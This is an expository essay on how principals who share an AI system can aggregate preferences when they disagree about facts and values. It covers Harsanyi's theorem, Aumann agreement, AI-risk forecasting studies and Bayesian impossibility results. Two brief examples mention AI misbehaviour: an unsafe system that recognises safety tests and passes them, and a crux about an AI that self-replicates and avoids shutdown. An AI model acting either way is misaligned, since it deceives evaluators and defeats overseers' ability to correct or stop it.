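# Aggregating preferences of stakeholders who disagree about facts as well as values

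## Beliefs, values and the choice of a policy for a shared AI system

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what several people want into one ranking that they can all act on. Economists and philosophers first worked on it for electorates and whole societies. The same problem arises when several parties share an AI system, for example when two companies build one jointly or two states agree by treaty on how one may operate. Each party with a say is a *principal*. The principals must choose a *policy*, which is a rule that specifies the system's action after each history of observations.

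Principals may want different policies because they value outcomes differently, or because they agree about what would be good but expect different things to happen. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, attribute much of the divergence of opinion in society to differences in belief, since nearly everybody wants peace and prosperity but people disagree about how to achieve them.

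### Two refusals with different causes

The simplest choice of policy is whether to deploy a system at all. Deployment is worth 5 if the system works and causes a large harm if it fails. Not deploying is worth 0.

Party A puts the chance of failure at 2% and the harm at −100. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives

0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−100) = 2.9

which is above zero, so A votes to deploy. Party B values the outcomes exactly as A does but puts failure at 10%:

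0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × (−100) = −5.5

B votes against. Party C shares A's 2% but weighs the harm four times as heavily against the same benefit, at −400:

0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−400) = −3.1

C votes against too.

A tally would show two votes to one against deployment and would not distinguish B from C, although different things would change their minds. With B's utilities, deployment is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below 5/105, or about 4.8%, so tests that lowered B's estimate to 4% would win B over. C already puts the chance at 2% but still opposes deployment, because C's threshold is 5/405, or about 1.2%. A containment measure that halved the harm would win over C, whose expected utility would rise to 0.9, but not B, whose expected utility would still be −0.5. A shares C's belief and B's utilities, and votes to deploy even though B and C are both against it.

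Decision theorists have standard names for the pieces of this calculation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets them out. *States* are the things outside the decision-maker's control that bear on the result: here, the system works or it fails. *Acts* are the options, deploying or not. An act and a state together fix an *outcome*. A party's *belief* is its probability for each state, also called a subjective probability because it measures that party's confidence. Its *utility function* is a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for it. The *expected utility* of an act *a* for party *i* is then

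EUᵢ(a) = Σₛ Pᵢ(s) × Uᵢ(outcome of a in s)

where the sum runs over all states *s*. Party *i* enters this formula twice, through P and through U. B differs from A in the P, and C differs from A in the U.

The gaps between a party's utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to take an umbrella. If staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, because multiplying all of one party's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes that party's choices.

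Economists distinguish "risk", as in roulette, where everybody can work from the same given odds, from "uncertainty", as in a horse race, where no odds are given. Deploying a new AI system looks much more like the horse race. To derive probabilities under uncertainty, economists rely on a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability distribution and a utility function that is unique up to its unit and zero. The probabilities will typically differ from person to person.

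To evaluate a policy that runs over many steps, a principal needs richer beliefs than a single probability of failure. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, model each principal as having its own decision problem. This contains the principal's probabilities for how the world will change after each action and for what the system will observe, and its utilities over whole sequences of states. The principals' problems must have the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, but can otherwise differ. Each principal still calculates an expected utility, now for a whole policy.

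### Before and after the uncertainty resolves

One can evaluate a choice *ex ante*, before the uncertainty resolves, or *ex post*, after it has. A, B and C disagree only ex ante, because all three will prefer having deployed the system if it works and not having deployed it if it fails.

Welfare economists have long held that a group should respect unanimous preferences, an idea they call the Pareto principle after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under the *ex ante Pareto principle*, the group should prefer one option to another if every party does so by its own beliefs and utilities before the uncertainty resolves. The ex post version applies only to unanimous preferences about final outcomes, so it cannot by itself settle a choice made under uncertainty. If the group makes that choice by expected utility, it needs its own probability of failure, and somebody has to decide what that probability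 is when A puts it at 2% and B at 10%.

The ex ante principle avoids the difficulty by taking each party's overall verdict as it stands. It gives no guidance on the vote above, since the three do not agree. But if B had come to favor deployment because of better tests, and C because of containment, the principle would require the group to deploy without anyone having to ask whose estimate was right. It appeals mainly because it defers to individual judgment in this way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, describe it as a form of ethical individualism, the view that a group has no interests beyond those of its members.

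### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed how much follows from this principle when combined with expected utility. Suppose that every individual ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, that the group also ranks them by expected utility, and that the two levels together satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle, in a version that covers indifference as well as preference. Then there are fixed weights such that the group's utility function is

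W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

up to an added constant. Harsanyi's original argument used only unanimous indifference, which leaves open the sign of the weights. Adding the requirement that the group side with anyone who gains when nobody loses allows all of them to be positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the sum by dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. The numbers here replace the letters in their example. Both people like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann gives an apple 0.6, so she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a 60% chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. Bob gives a strawberry 0.8. On the group's scale, a banana each is worth 1 and a coconut each is worth 0. Let *x* be the value on that scale of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

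A fair coin decides what Ann and Bob receive. Under the first arrangement, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. Under the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of her apple and Bob has an even chance of his strawberry under both arrangements, so each is indifferent between them, and the group must be indifferent too. If *x* is the group's value for "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" and coconuts for both are worth zero, the first arrangement is worth half of *x*. The second is worth half the sum of the values of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" and "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob", so *x* equals that sum.

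Each of these two outcomes is now easy to price. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has a stake, and the group must follow her ranking. Her apple is therefore worth 0.6 of whatever the group assigns to her having a banana while Bob has a coconut. Call that amount *w*, and call the corresponding amount for Bob *v*. Then

x = 0.6w + 0.8v

The weights *w* and *v* are fixed in the sense that they would stay the same with other fruit, though the 0.6 and the 0.8 would change. If the group counts Ann and Bob equally, each weight is 0.5 and *x* is 0.7.

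This argument works only if Bob believes the coin is fair. If he thought heads 70% likely, he would no longer be indifferent between the two arrangements. He would prefer the first, which would give him a 70% chance of the strawberry instead of 30%. Harsanyi's setting rules out such differences in belief because, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, all individuals face the same lotteries and differ only in their preferences. Greaves's formula for the theorem, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, multiplies everyone's utility for outcome *x* by a single probability p(x).

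A and C satisfy this condition, since both put the probability of failure at 2%. With equal weights, the average of their expected utilities is (2.9 − 3.1)/2 = −0.1. Averaging their utilities for each outcome first gives 5 for success and −250 for failure, and the expected value is again 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 250 = −0.1. Mongin and Pivato show in general that a group with a common probability gets the same answer whether it aggregates ex ante, as in the first calculation, or ex post, as in the second. B and C differ in both belief and utility, and for such pairs the theorem becomes an impossibility result.

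Even where the theorem holds, it does not determine the weights. If all of C's utilities are divided by four, the benefit becomes 1.25 and the harm −100, but C's preferences stay the same. C's expected utility is then −0.775, the equal-weight average with A is about 1.06, and the group now deploys. "Equal weights" has no meaning without a common unit, and utilities that record only each person's own preferences do not supply one. The principals have to bargain over the weights or adopt an outside ethical standard.

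Critics have also attacked the premises. In the coin toss, the first arrangement always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while the second always leaves only one of them with a coconut. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the first, though neither Ann nor Bob does. Greaves lists this among the reasons for rejecting the ex ante Pareto principle. She also lists an objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that matters more for principals who disagree about facts, which is that people's empirical beliefs do not deserve the same deference as their tastes. A separate, long-running dispute, named in Greaves's title, is about whether utilities derived from choices under risk measure well-being, and so whether Harsanyi defended utilitarianism or only a formula that resembles it. Principals choosing a policy do not need to settle this dispute, because they need terms that all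 of them can accept, and for this it is enough that the utilities represent what each of them prefers.

Critch and Russell extend the theorem to that setting. They look for a *Pareto-optimal policy*, one for which any change that raises one principal's expected utility lowers another's, with each principal's expected utility calculated from their own beliefs. When the principals start with the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, and the weights stay fixed for as long as the system acts.

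### Where beliefs and values enter a safety guarantee

Expected utility keeps beliefs and values in separate factors, and one proposal for AI safety makes a similar division. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, because testers may miss a serious failure. It calls for developers to supply a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* is a formal description that predicts the effects of the system's actions. A *safety specification* formally states which outcomes, or which probabilities of them, are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or, failing that, a weaker result, such as a bound on the probability of a violation.

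One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen and to accept those with beneficial uses. For each sequence, the system has to verify that the risk of harmful use is below a fixed limit. The danger a sequence poses is a question for the world model, while the specification defines how much danger is tolerable.

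The three parties from the deployment vote fit the same scheme. Each party's estimate of the probability of failure serves as a very small world model, and the break-even probability computed from that party's utilities serves as a specification.

| Party | Chance of failure (world model) | Highest acceptable chance (specification) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4.8% | Pass |
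| B | 10% | 4.8% | Fail |
| C | 2% | 1.2% | Fail |

The verifier only compares the two columns. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the verification that made several nuclear treaties possible, and see it as useful for parties who distrust one another, because each can check the certificate without trusting whoever produced it. This addresses distrust about the checking, but it gives B no reason to accept the 2%, because the proof still assumes A's world model. B can at least see that assumption and challenge it. The framework also allows a set of world models, or a distribution over them, instead of a single one.

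The division is less clean in practice than in the table. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model err on the side of caution where feasible, but how cautious it should be depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. They also concede that "harm" is vague and has contested edge cases, so two parties may endorse the same written specification but mean different things by it.

On values, they hold that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation", but they do not work out a procedure. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lists finding one among the programme's open problems. She is looking for processes in which diverse stakeholders deliberate over acceptable risk, and for quantitative bargaining solutions that combine their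 preferences. Such work could help A and C settle on a threshold between 1.2% and 4.8%. B already shares A's threshold but disputes the 2%.

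## Why informed parties can go on disagreeing about facts

A puts the chance of failure at 2% and B puts it at 10%, and both would rather have an accurate number than keep their own. Talking is the obvious remedy. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain assumptions, people who know each other's estimates well enough cannot go on disagreeing. If principals met those assumptions, their differences in belief would be temporary, and Harsanyi's theorem would apply once they had talked.

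### Agreement through announced estimates

A person's *prior* is the probability they give an event before seeing any evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they reach by updating the prior on what they learn. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if their evidence is quite different and neither shows it to the other.

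Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each sees one toss in private. One sees heads and gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. The other sees tails and gives heads a 1/3 chance. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both then know the coin has landed once each way, so they move to 1/2.

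Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen. Three heads and a tail also lead to 2/3, so somebody who hears that number cannot tell whether the other has seen one toss or four, and may give more weight to their own tosses. But the revised estimates also carry information, and the two can announce those too. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that these exchanges end in agreement if the two share a prior and there are only finitely many things each could have learned.

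The proof of Aumann's theorem starts from everything that is common knowledge between the two people. This leaves open several possibilities about what the first person has seen, but that person's posterior must be the same number, q₁, in all of them, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The first person's probability for the event given only the common knowledge is an average of these equal posteriors, so it is also q₁. By the same argument, the second person's is q₂. If they share a prior, these two probabilities are the same, so q₁ = q₂. If their priors differ, q₁ and q₂ can differ.

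Common knowledge is a stronger condition than knowing each other's estimates. Another of Aumann's examples has four equally likely states, which could be conditions of an AI system that fails in conditions 1 and 4 and works in 2 and 3. A's tests show whether the condition is one of the first two or one of the last two, while B's tests show only whether it is condition 4. If the system is in condition 1, A knows it is in 1 or 2 and puts the probability of failure at 1/2. B has ruled out only 4 and puts the probability at 1/3. Each can deduce the other's estimate, and they still disagree. But their estimates are not common knowledge, because B thinks condition 3 is possible, and in condition 3 A would not know whether B had detected condition 4.

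If they share their estimates, the disagreement goes away. Once B has announced 1/3, both know that condition 4 does not hold. If condition 3 held, A would now be sure that the system works and would lower the estimate to zero. So when A repeats 1/2, B learns from the unchanged estimate that condition 3 does not hold either, and moves to 1/2 as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two people can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. They can also agree before they have shared all they know. Suppose a system fails only when exactly one of its two components is faulty, and each component has an even chance of being faulty. If A inspects one component and B the other, both announce a 1/2 probability of failure, and further announcements change nothing, although their combined findings would show whether the system fails. Such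 cases are rare, but principals can avoid them by exchanging evidence instead of probabilities.

### Why private information is no reason to bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, apply similar reasoning to bets and other trades. Their traders do not seek risk, and have already made every trade worth making given their priors. Each then receives private information. The traders may disagree about how likely each state of the world is, but they must agree on how likely each piece of information is in each state. Under these conditions, if it is common knowledge that a new trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it, then everyone is indifferent between trading and not. If they all dislike risk, no trade takes place. The only remaining motive to trade is to gain at someone else's expense, so the other side's willingness to trade is evidence against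 accepting.

In one example, two people can bet a dollar at even odds on which of two events will happen. One of five signals occurs, and neither person learns exactly which. The first person knows it is signal 3 or 4, which makes the first event 2/3 likely. The second knows it is signal 2 or 3, which makes the second event 2/3 likely, so both want to bet.

Before betting, each person should consider when the other would accept. The second person can identify signal 1, which makes the first event 80% likely, and would refuse the bet after seeing it. So if the first person knew only that the signal was 1 or 2, the second person's acceptance would point to signal 2, which is bad for the first person, who should refuse too. By the same reasoning, the second person should refuse when they know that the signal is 4 or 5. If the second person does accept, the first person can now infer that the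 signal is 3, where the two events are equally likely, so the bet is worth nothing to either of them even though it first looked good to both.

Principals who still want to bet against each other after thinking it through must therefore differ in something other than private information, such as their priors or their reading of the evidence. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) cites the large volume of financial trade as a sign that such differences matter in practice. This evidence is imperfect because people also trade to share risks, and Milgrom and Stokey's result applies only once they have no such reason left to trade.

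### Whether reasonable people must share a prior

Harsanyi defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He did not think this refuted the common prior, because each might suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

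Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking where priors come from. In his example, two astronomers have the same data but different priors, so one thinks the universe is infinite and the other thinks it is finite. Hanson has each of them imagine an earlier self who does not yet know which prior they will get. His *pre-rationality* condition requires an astronomer's prior to equal what this earlier self would believe on learning which priors everyone had received.

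Suppose one astronomer accepts that the two priors could just as easily have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. Learning who received which prior would then provide no information about the universe, so the earlier self would hold the same belief either way. But pre-rationality requires that belief to match one prior under the actual assignment and the other prior under the swap, so the two priors must be the same.

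An astronomer who wants to keep a prior that differs from a colleague's has to believe that the real size of the universe influenced their own prior in a way that it did not influence the colleague's. Such facts do not shape people's genes or upbringing in this way. If B inherited a pessimistic temperament, it was not because AI systems are dangerous, so on Hanson's argument B should not let that temperament affect the 10%.

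Pre-rationality is open to dispute. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a commentary on Hanson's paper, calls the paper "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration. One difficulty is that the earlier self also needs a prior to judge how priors arise, so any series of such checks must start from some prior. Hanson also does not require the earlier selves to agree, so two people can both be pre-rational and keep different priors if they disagree about where those priors came from.

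Andrew Critch, co-author of *Servant of Many Masters*, thinks Aumann's premises describe real people badly. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he argues that a person's prior, in any reasonable sense, formed long ago under the influence of genes and culture, before the person had met many others. He also doubts that people often have true common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems may narrow their dispute to a concrete prediction, that people without privacy will be distressed, and still mean different things by "distressed". In his experience, talking for longer always uncovers a confusion like this or a difference in information.

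None of this contradicts Hanson, who is concerned with what rational people would believe. But it matters to principals in practice, because they should keep talking if they have mostly misunderstood each other, whereas talking can only help so much if they have different priors.

Even people who share a prior might go on disagreeing. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds four unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof. One is that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share, and another is that they have common knowledge that both update in the standard way. Lederman weakens each assumption in turn and constructs cases in which people share a prior, update correctly, have common knowledge of each other's posteriors and still disagree.

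Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that seeing enough of the same evidence will reliably bring people to the same beliefs, whatever their priors, only if they are certain how to interpret it. Suppose A and B both start with an even chance that a system is safe, then watch it pass 99% of a very long series of tests. A considers that pass rate nine times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, and so becomes 90% confident that the system is safe. B suspects that an unsafe system would recognise the tests and pass them just as often, and so stays at 50%. More tests would not bring them closer, because the results would only confirm the 99% pass rate, which neither of them disputes.

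Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a vanishingly small amount of such doubt can leave people's beliefs far apart in the end. In their main example, agreement breaks down if the probability of extreme pass rates falls off slowly, but not if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. Beliefs can also stay close for a long time before they separate.

### How far discussion has moved views on AI risk

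If A has test results that B has not seen, A can share them. If they mean different things by "failure", they can agree on a definition. But even after sharing everything, they may still have different priors or interpret the tests differently. Their two estimates alone are not enough to tell which kind of disagreement they have. To find out, they can exchange what they know and see how much of the gap remains. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with disagreements about AI risk.

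Its first attempt was a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Some were experts and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*) report that neither group materially changed the other's views, although the organisers had given both an incentive to share their best arguments.

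The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the outcomes so far do not show which group to trust. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that the institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. They read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and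 31 hours for the concerned experts.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |

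Even the five-point fall among the concerned was partly due to events outside the discussion. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the result may not apply to principals in general, because the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder had referred some of the concerned experts.

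Participants also looked for *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change their estimates most. These answers were usually due by 2030. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in public arguments about AI, were not a strong crux.

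A consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer to a crux, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So two sides can expect the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates, on average, only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

Most of the gap came from differences in longer-term expectations and general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. Both groups said they would change their estimates considerably if their peers changed theirs. This is close to what Aumann's theorem predicts, since they treated other people's opinions as evidence, but they mainly did this with people they already trusted.

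Newer surveys also find that near-term forecasts differ less than views on catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters differed on few of the early questions, which were mostly about AI's progress and its effects on work, science and energy. Where they did differ, the experts expected more progress. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel updated its forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 in the eighth round, when it returned for the first time to a question from the opening round in the summer of 2025.

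Near-term results may be better evidence of when powerful AI will arrive than of whether it will be dangerous. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Most of the questions from the 2023 project will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* does not settle how much to trust the side that proves right about 2030 on questions about 2100.

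## Why respecting every unanimous choice leads to dictatorship when beliefs differ

People who disagree about both facts and values can still all prefer the same option. The ex ante Pareto principle then requires the group to choose it. When everyone has the same probabilities, a group can obey this principle and maximise expected utility by using Harsanyi's weighted sum of members' utilities. When beliefs differ as well as utilities, a group can usually do both only by adopting one member's beliefs and utilities as its own.

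### Two people who agree for opposite reasons

Two people must choose between a safe act, which is worth 0.6 to each of them, and an act *a*, which yields outcome *c* if event E occurs and outcome *d* if it does not. Person 1 gives E a probability of 0.8, and values *c* at 1 and *d* at 0. Person 2 gives E a probability of 0.2, and values *c* at 0 and *d* at 1. Person 1's expected utility for *a* is

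0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

and person 2's is

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

so both prefer *a*. Now suppose the group averages their beliefs and their utilities. E has a probability of 0.5, and *c* and *d* are worth 0.5 each, so *a* is worth only 0.5. The group picks the safe act, which neither of them wants.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this kind of conflict in 1968, in discussing how to combine the opinions of several experts. Gilboa and colleagues report that he thought it correct to go by the averages, even against the experts' unanimous choice. The conflict also arises with less symmetric numbers than those above. In Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, one person prefers an option by 5.0 to 4.4 and the other prefers it by 6.9 to 4.1, but averaging their beliefs and utilities favours the alternative by 6 to 4.45.

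Other ways of combining the two people's views do better, but only if they are lopsided. Let the group give E a probability *q*, and put a weight *w* on person 1's utilities and 1 − *w* on person 2's. Then *c* is worth *w* to the group, *d* is worth 1 − *w*, and *a* is worth

qw + (1 − q)(1 − w) = ½ + 2(q − ½)(w − ½)

The safe act is still worth 0.6, so the group prefers *a* only if (q − ½)(w − ½) is greater than 0.05. The two factors must have the same sign, so a group that leans towards one person's belief must also lean towards that person's utilities. If the group weights both people's utilities equally, it won't prefer *a* for any value of *q*. Even if the group accepts person 1's probability of 0.8, it must give person 1's utilities more than two thirds of the weight to prefer *a*.

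Other unanimous choices remove the group's remaining freedom. Suppose both people also value some good outcome at 1 and some bad outcome at 0. A lottery between these outcomes at agreed odds can serve as a safe act of any value in between. Both people would still choose *a* over any safe act worth less than 0.8, so a group that respects every unanimous choice must value *a* at 0.8 or more.

The group cannot value *a* at 0.8 by being more confident than either person. A bet that yields the good outcome if E occurs and the bad one otherwise is worth 0.8 to person 1 and 0.2 to person 2. Both prefer any safe act worth more than 0.8 to this bet, so the group must too, which means that *q* cannot be above 0.8. By similar reasoning, *q* cannot be below 0.2. Within these limits, *a* is worth 0.8 to the group only if *q* = 0.8 and *w* = 1, which copies person 1 completely, or *q* = 0.2 and *w* = 0,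 which copies person 2 completely.

Much smaller differences in belief cause the same problem. Suppose one party puts the chance that a system fails at 2% and another puts it at 10%. Let E be the event that the system fails or that, if it works, a lottery with a 47% chance of winning is won. The parties then give E probabilities of about 48% and 52%, on opposite sides of even odds. If the party at 52% prefers *c* and the party at 48% prefers *d*, both will prefer *a* to an act with the two outcomes swapped. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) shows that in Savage's framework, where events can be divided as finely as one likes, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

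### The theorems

The first result of this kind came from Richard Zeckhauser, and Raiffa reported it without proof in his 1968 book. *Assessment of Group Preferences and Group Uncertainty for Decision Making* (Seaver, 1976) quotes Raiffa's statement of the result, which covers any procedure that combines utilities and probabilities separately and does not single out one person to dictate both. For every such procedure, one can construct a case in which all the experts agree on an act but the procedure selects another.

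Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved a theorem about procedures that a group could apply whatever its members believed and wanted. The members and the group all maximise expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser impose these conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its utilities only on the members' utilities.
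- If all members have the same beliefs, the group has them too.
- The group never chooses an option when every member would prefer another.

They conclude that the procedure for beliefs must be dictatorial. There is one member whose probabilities the group adopts, whatever the others think.

This leaves open whether a particular group, whose members' beliefs and utilities are already known, might find a compromise of its own. To address this question, Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, studied one given set of members' preferences instead of a general procedure. The members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, but the group need not derive its beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its utilities only from their utilities. Only a Pareto principle links the group's preferences to the members', and the outcome depends on which version the group accepts.

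Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the results for two people in a simpler framework, where outcomes can include lotteries with known odds. The two people assign different probabilities, and their utility functions are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed.

| Version of the Pareto principle | What it requires | What follows for two people |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | If both are indifferent, so is the group | The group has one person's beliefs, and either that person's utilities or their exact reverse |
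| Weak preference | If both find one act at least as good as another, so does the group | The group has one person's beliefs and utilities |
| Weak Pareto | If both strictly prefer one act, so does the group | The group has one person's beliefs and utilities |
| Strict Pareto | If both find one act at least as good and at least one strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it | No group preference is possible |

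A "dictator" here is a person whose numbers are the same as the group's. Strict Pareto rules out even a dictator, because the group would have to adopt the other person's preference whenever the dictator was indifferent. If person 1 is the dictator in the example, the group is indifferent between *a* and a safe act worth 0.8 to person 1 and 0.7 to person 2. But person 2 strictly prefers *a*, so strict Pareto requires the group to prefer it too.

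With three or more members, the theorems need stronger assumptions about how much people differ. If no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', the group must have one member's utilities. If each member has a preference between some two outcomes or lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between, the group must have one member's probabilities. When both conditions hold, the utilities and probabilities must come from the same member. Strict Pareto is impossible to satisfy under the first condition unless all the members' utilities are equivalent or exactly opposed, and under the second unless all their probabilities are identical.

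Some compromises are still possible when these conditions fail. We can add two people to the example, person 3 with person 1's belief and person 2's utilities, and person 4 with person 2's belief and person 1's utilities. Persons 3 and 4 each expect 0.2 from *a*, so the average of the four expected utilities is 0.5, the same as the averaged beliefs and utilities give. The same holds for every other act. Because beliefs are unrelated to tastes in this group, it can use the averages without overruling a unanimous preference, though few real groups will be balanced so exactly.

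### How the proof works

Let P₀ and U₀ be the group's probabilities and utilities, and let everyone's utility be zero for some reference outcome. The proof begins by applying Harsanyi's reasoning to acts instead of lotteries. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its expected utility for any act must be a weighted sum of theirs, with fixed weights wᵢ.

Now take an act that yields outcome *x* in one state *s* and the reference outcome in every other state. Only state *s* contributes to anyone's expected utility, so

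P₀(s) U₀(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(s) Uᵢ(x)

An act that yields *x* in every state has no uncertainty about it, so everyone's probabilities drop out:

U₀(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(x)

Substituting this expression for U₀ into the equation before it gives

Σᵢ wᵢ [P₀(s) − Pᵢ(s)] Uᵢ(x) = 0

for every state and every outcome. Suppose that one member cares about the difference between two outcomes and nobody else does. Replacing one of these outcomes with the other changes only that member's term, but the sum must stay at zero. So either the member has no weight, or the member's probabilities are the same as the group's. If every member has such a pair of outcomes, then everyone who counts at all must have the same beliefs. If no two members share the same beliefs, only one of them can count.

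In the deployment vote, the last equation can hold in only two ways. The group can use the 2% that A and C share and give weight to both of them, but none to B. Or it can choose a figure between A's 2% and B's 10% and use the utilities that A and B share, but then C has no weight.

They don't face this problem in the actual vote, because they disagree about deployment. The theorems assume that the group must rank every conceivable way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that would bring all the benefits of a working system if the system failed. A group that faces only a few real options may never encounter a unanimous choice that conflicts with its compromise. But a group choosing a policy for an AI system that will act in many situations cannot count on avoiding such a conflict.

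### What it costs to avoid dictatorship

According to Mongin, weakening the Pareto principle is the most popular solution because most writers on the subject would rather give it up than give up the group's rationality. The group can then average beliefs and utilities and choose the safe act. It keeps the principle for outcomes, but overrules both people when they agree on *a*. This is a loss only if agreement of this kind deserves respect, and Mongin argues that it does not.

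Giving up the ex ante principle also creates a practical problem, because the alternatives require more information. Mongin imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new insurance policy and can learn only how they rank the possible versions. Those rankings are enough to apply the ex ante principle, but to average the experts' beliefs and utilities separately, the insurer would need each expert's probabilities and utilities. Gilboa and colleagues need the same information for their milder restriction, which keeps the principle only for acts whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that even this restricted principle can mislead when people agree on a probability only because they have different private information.

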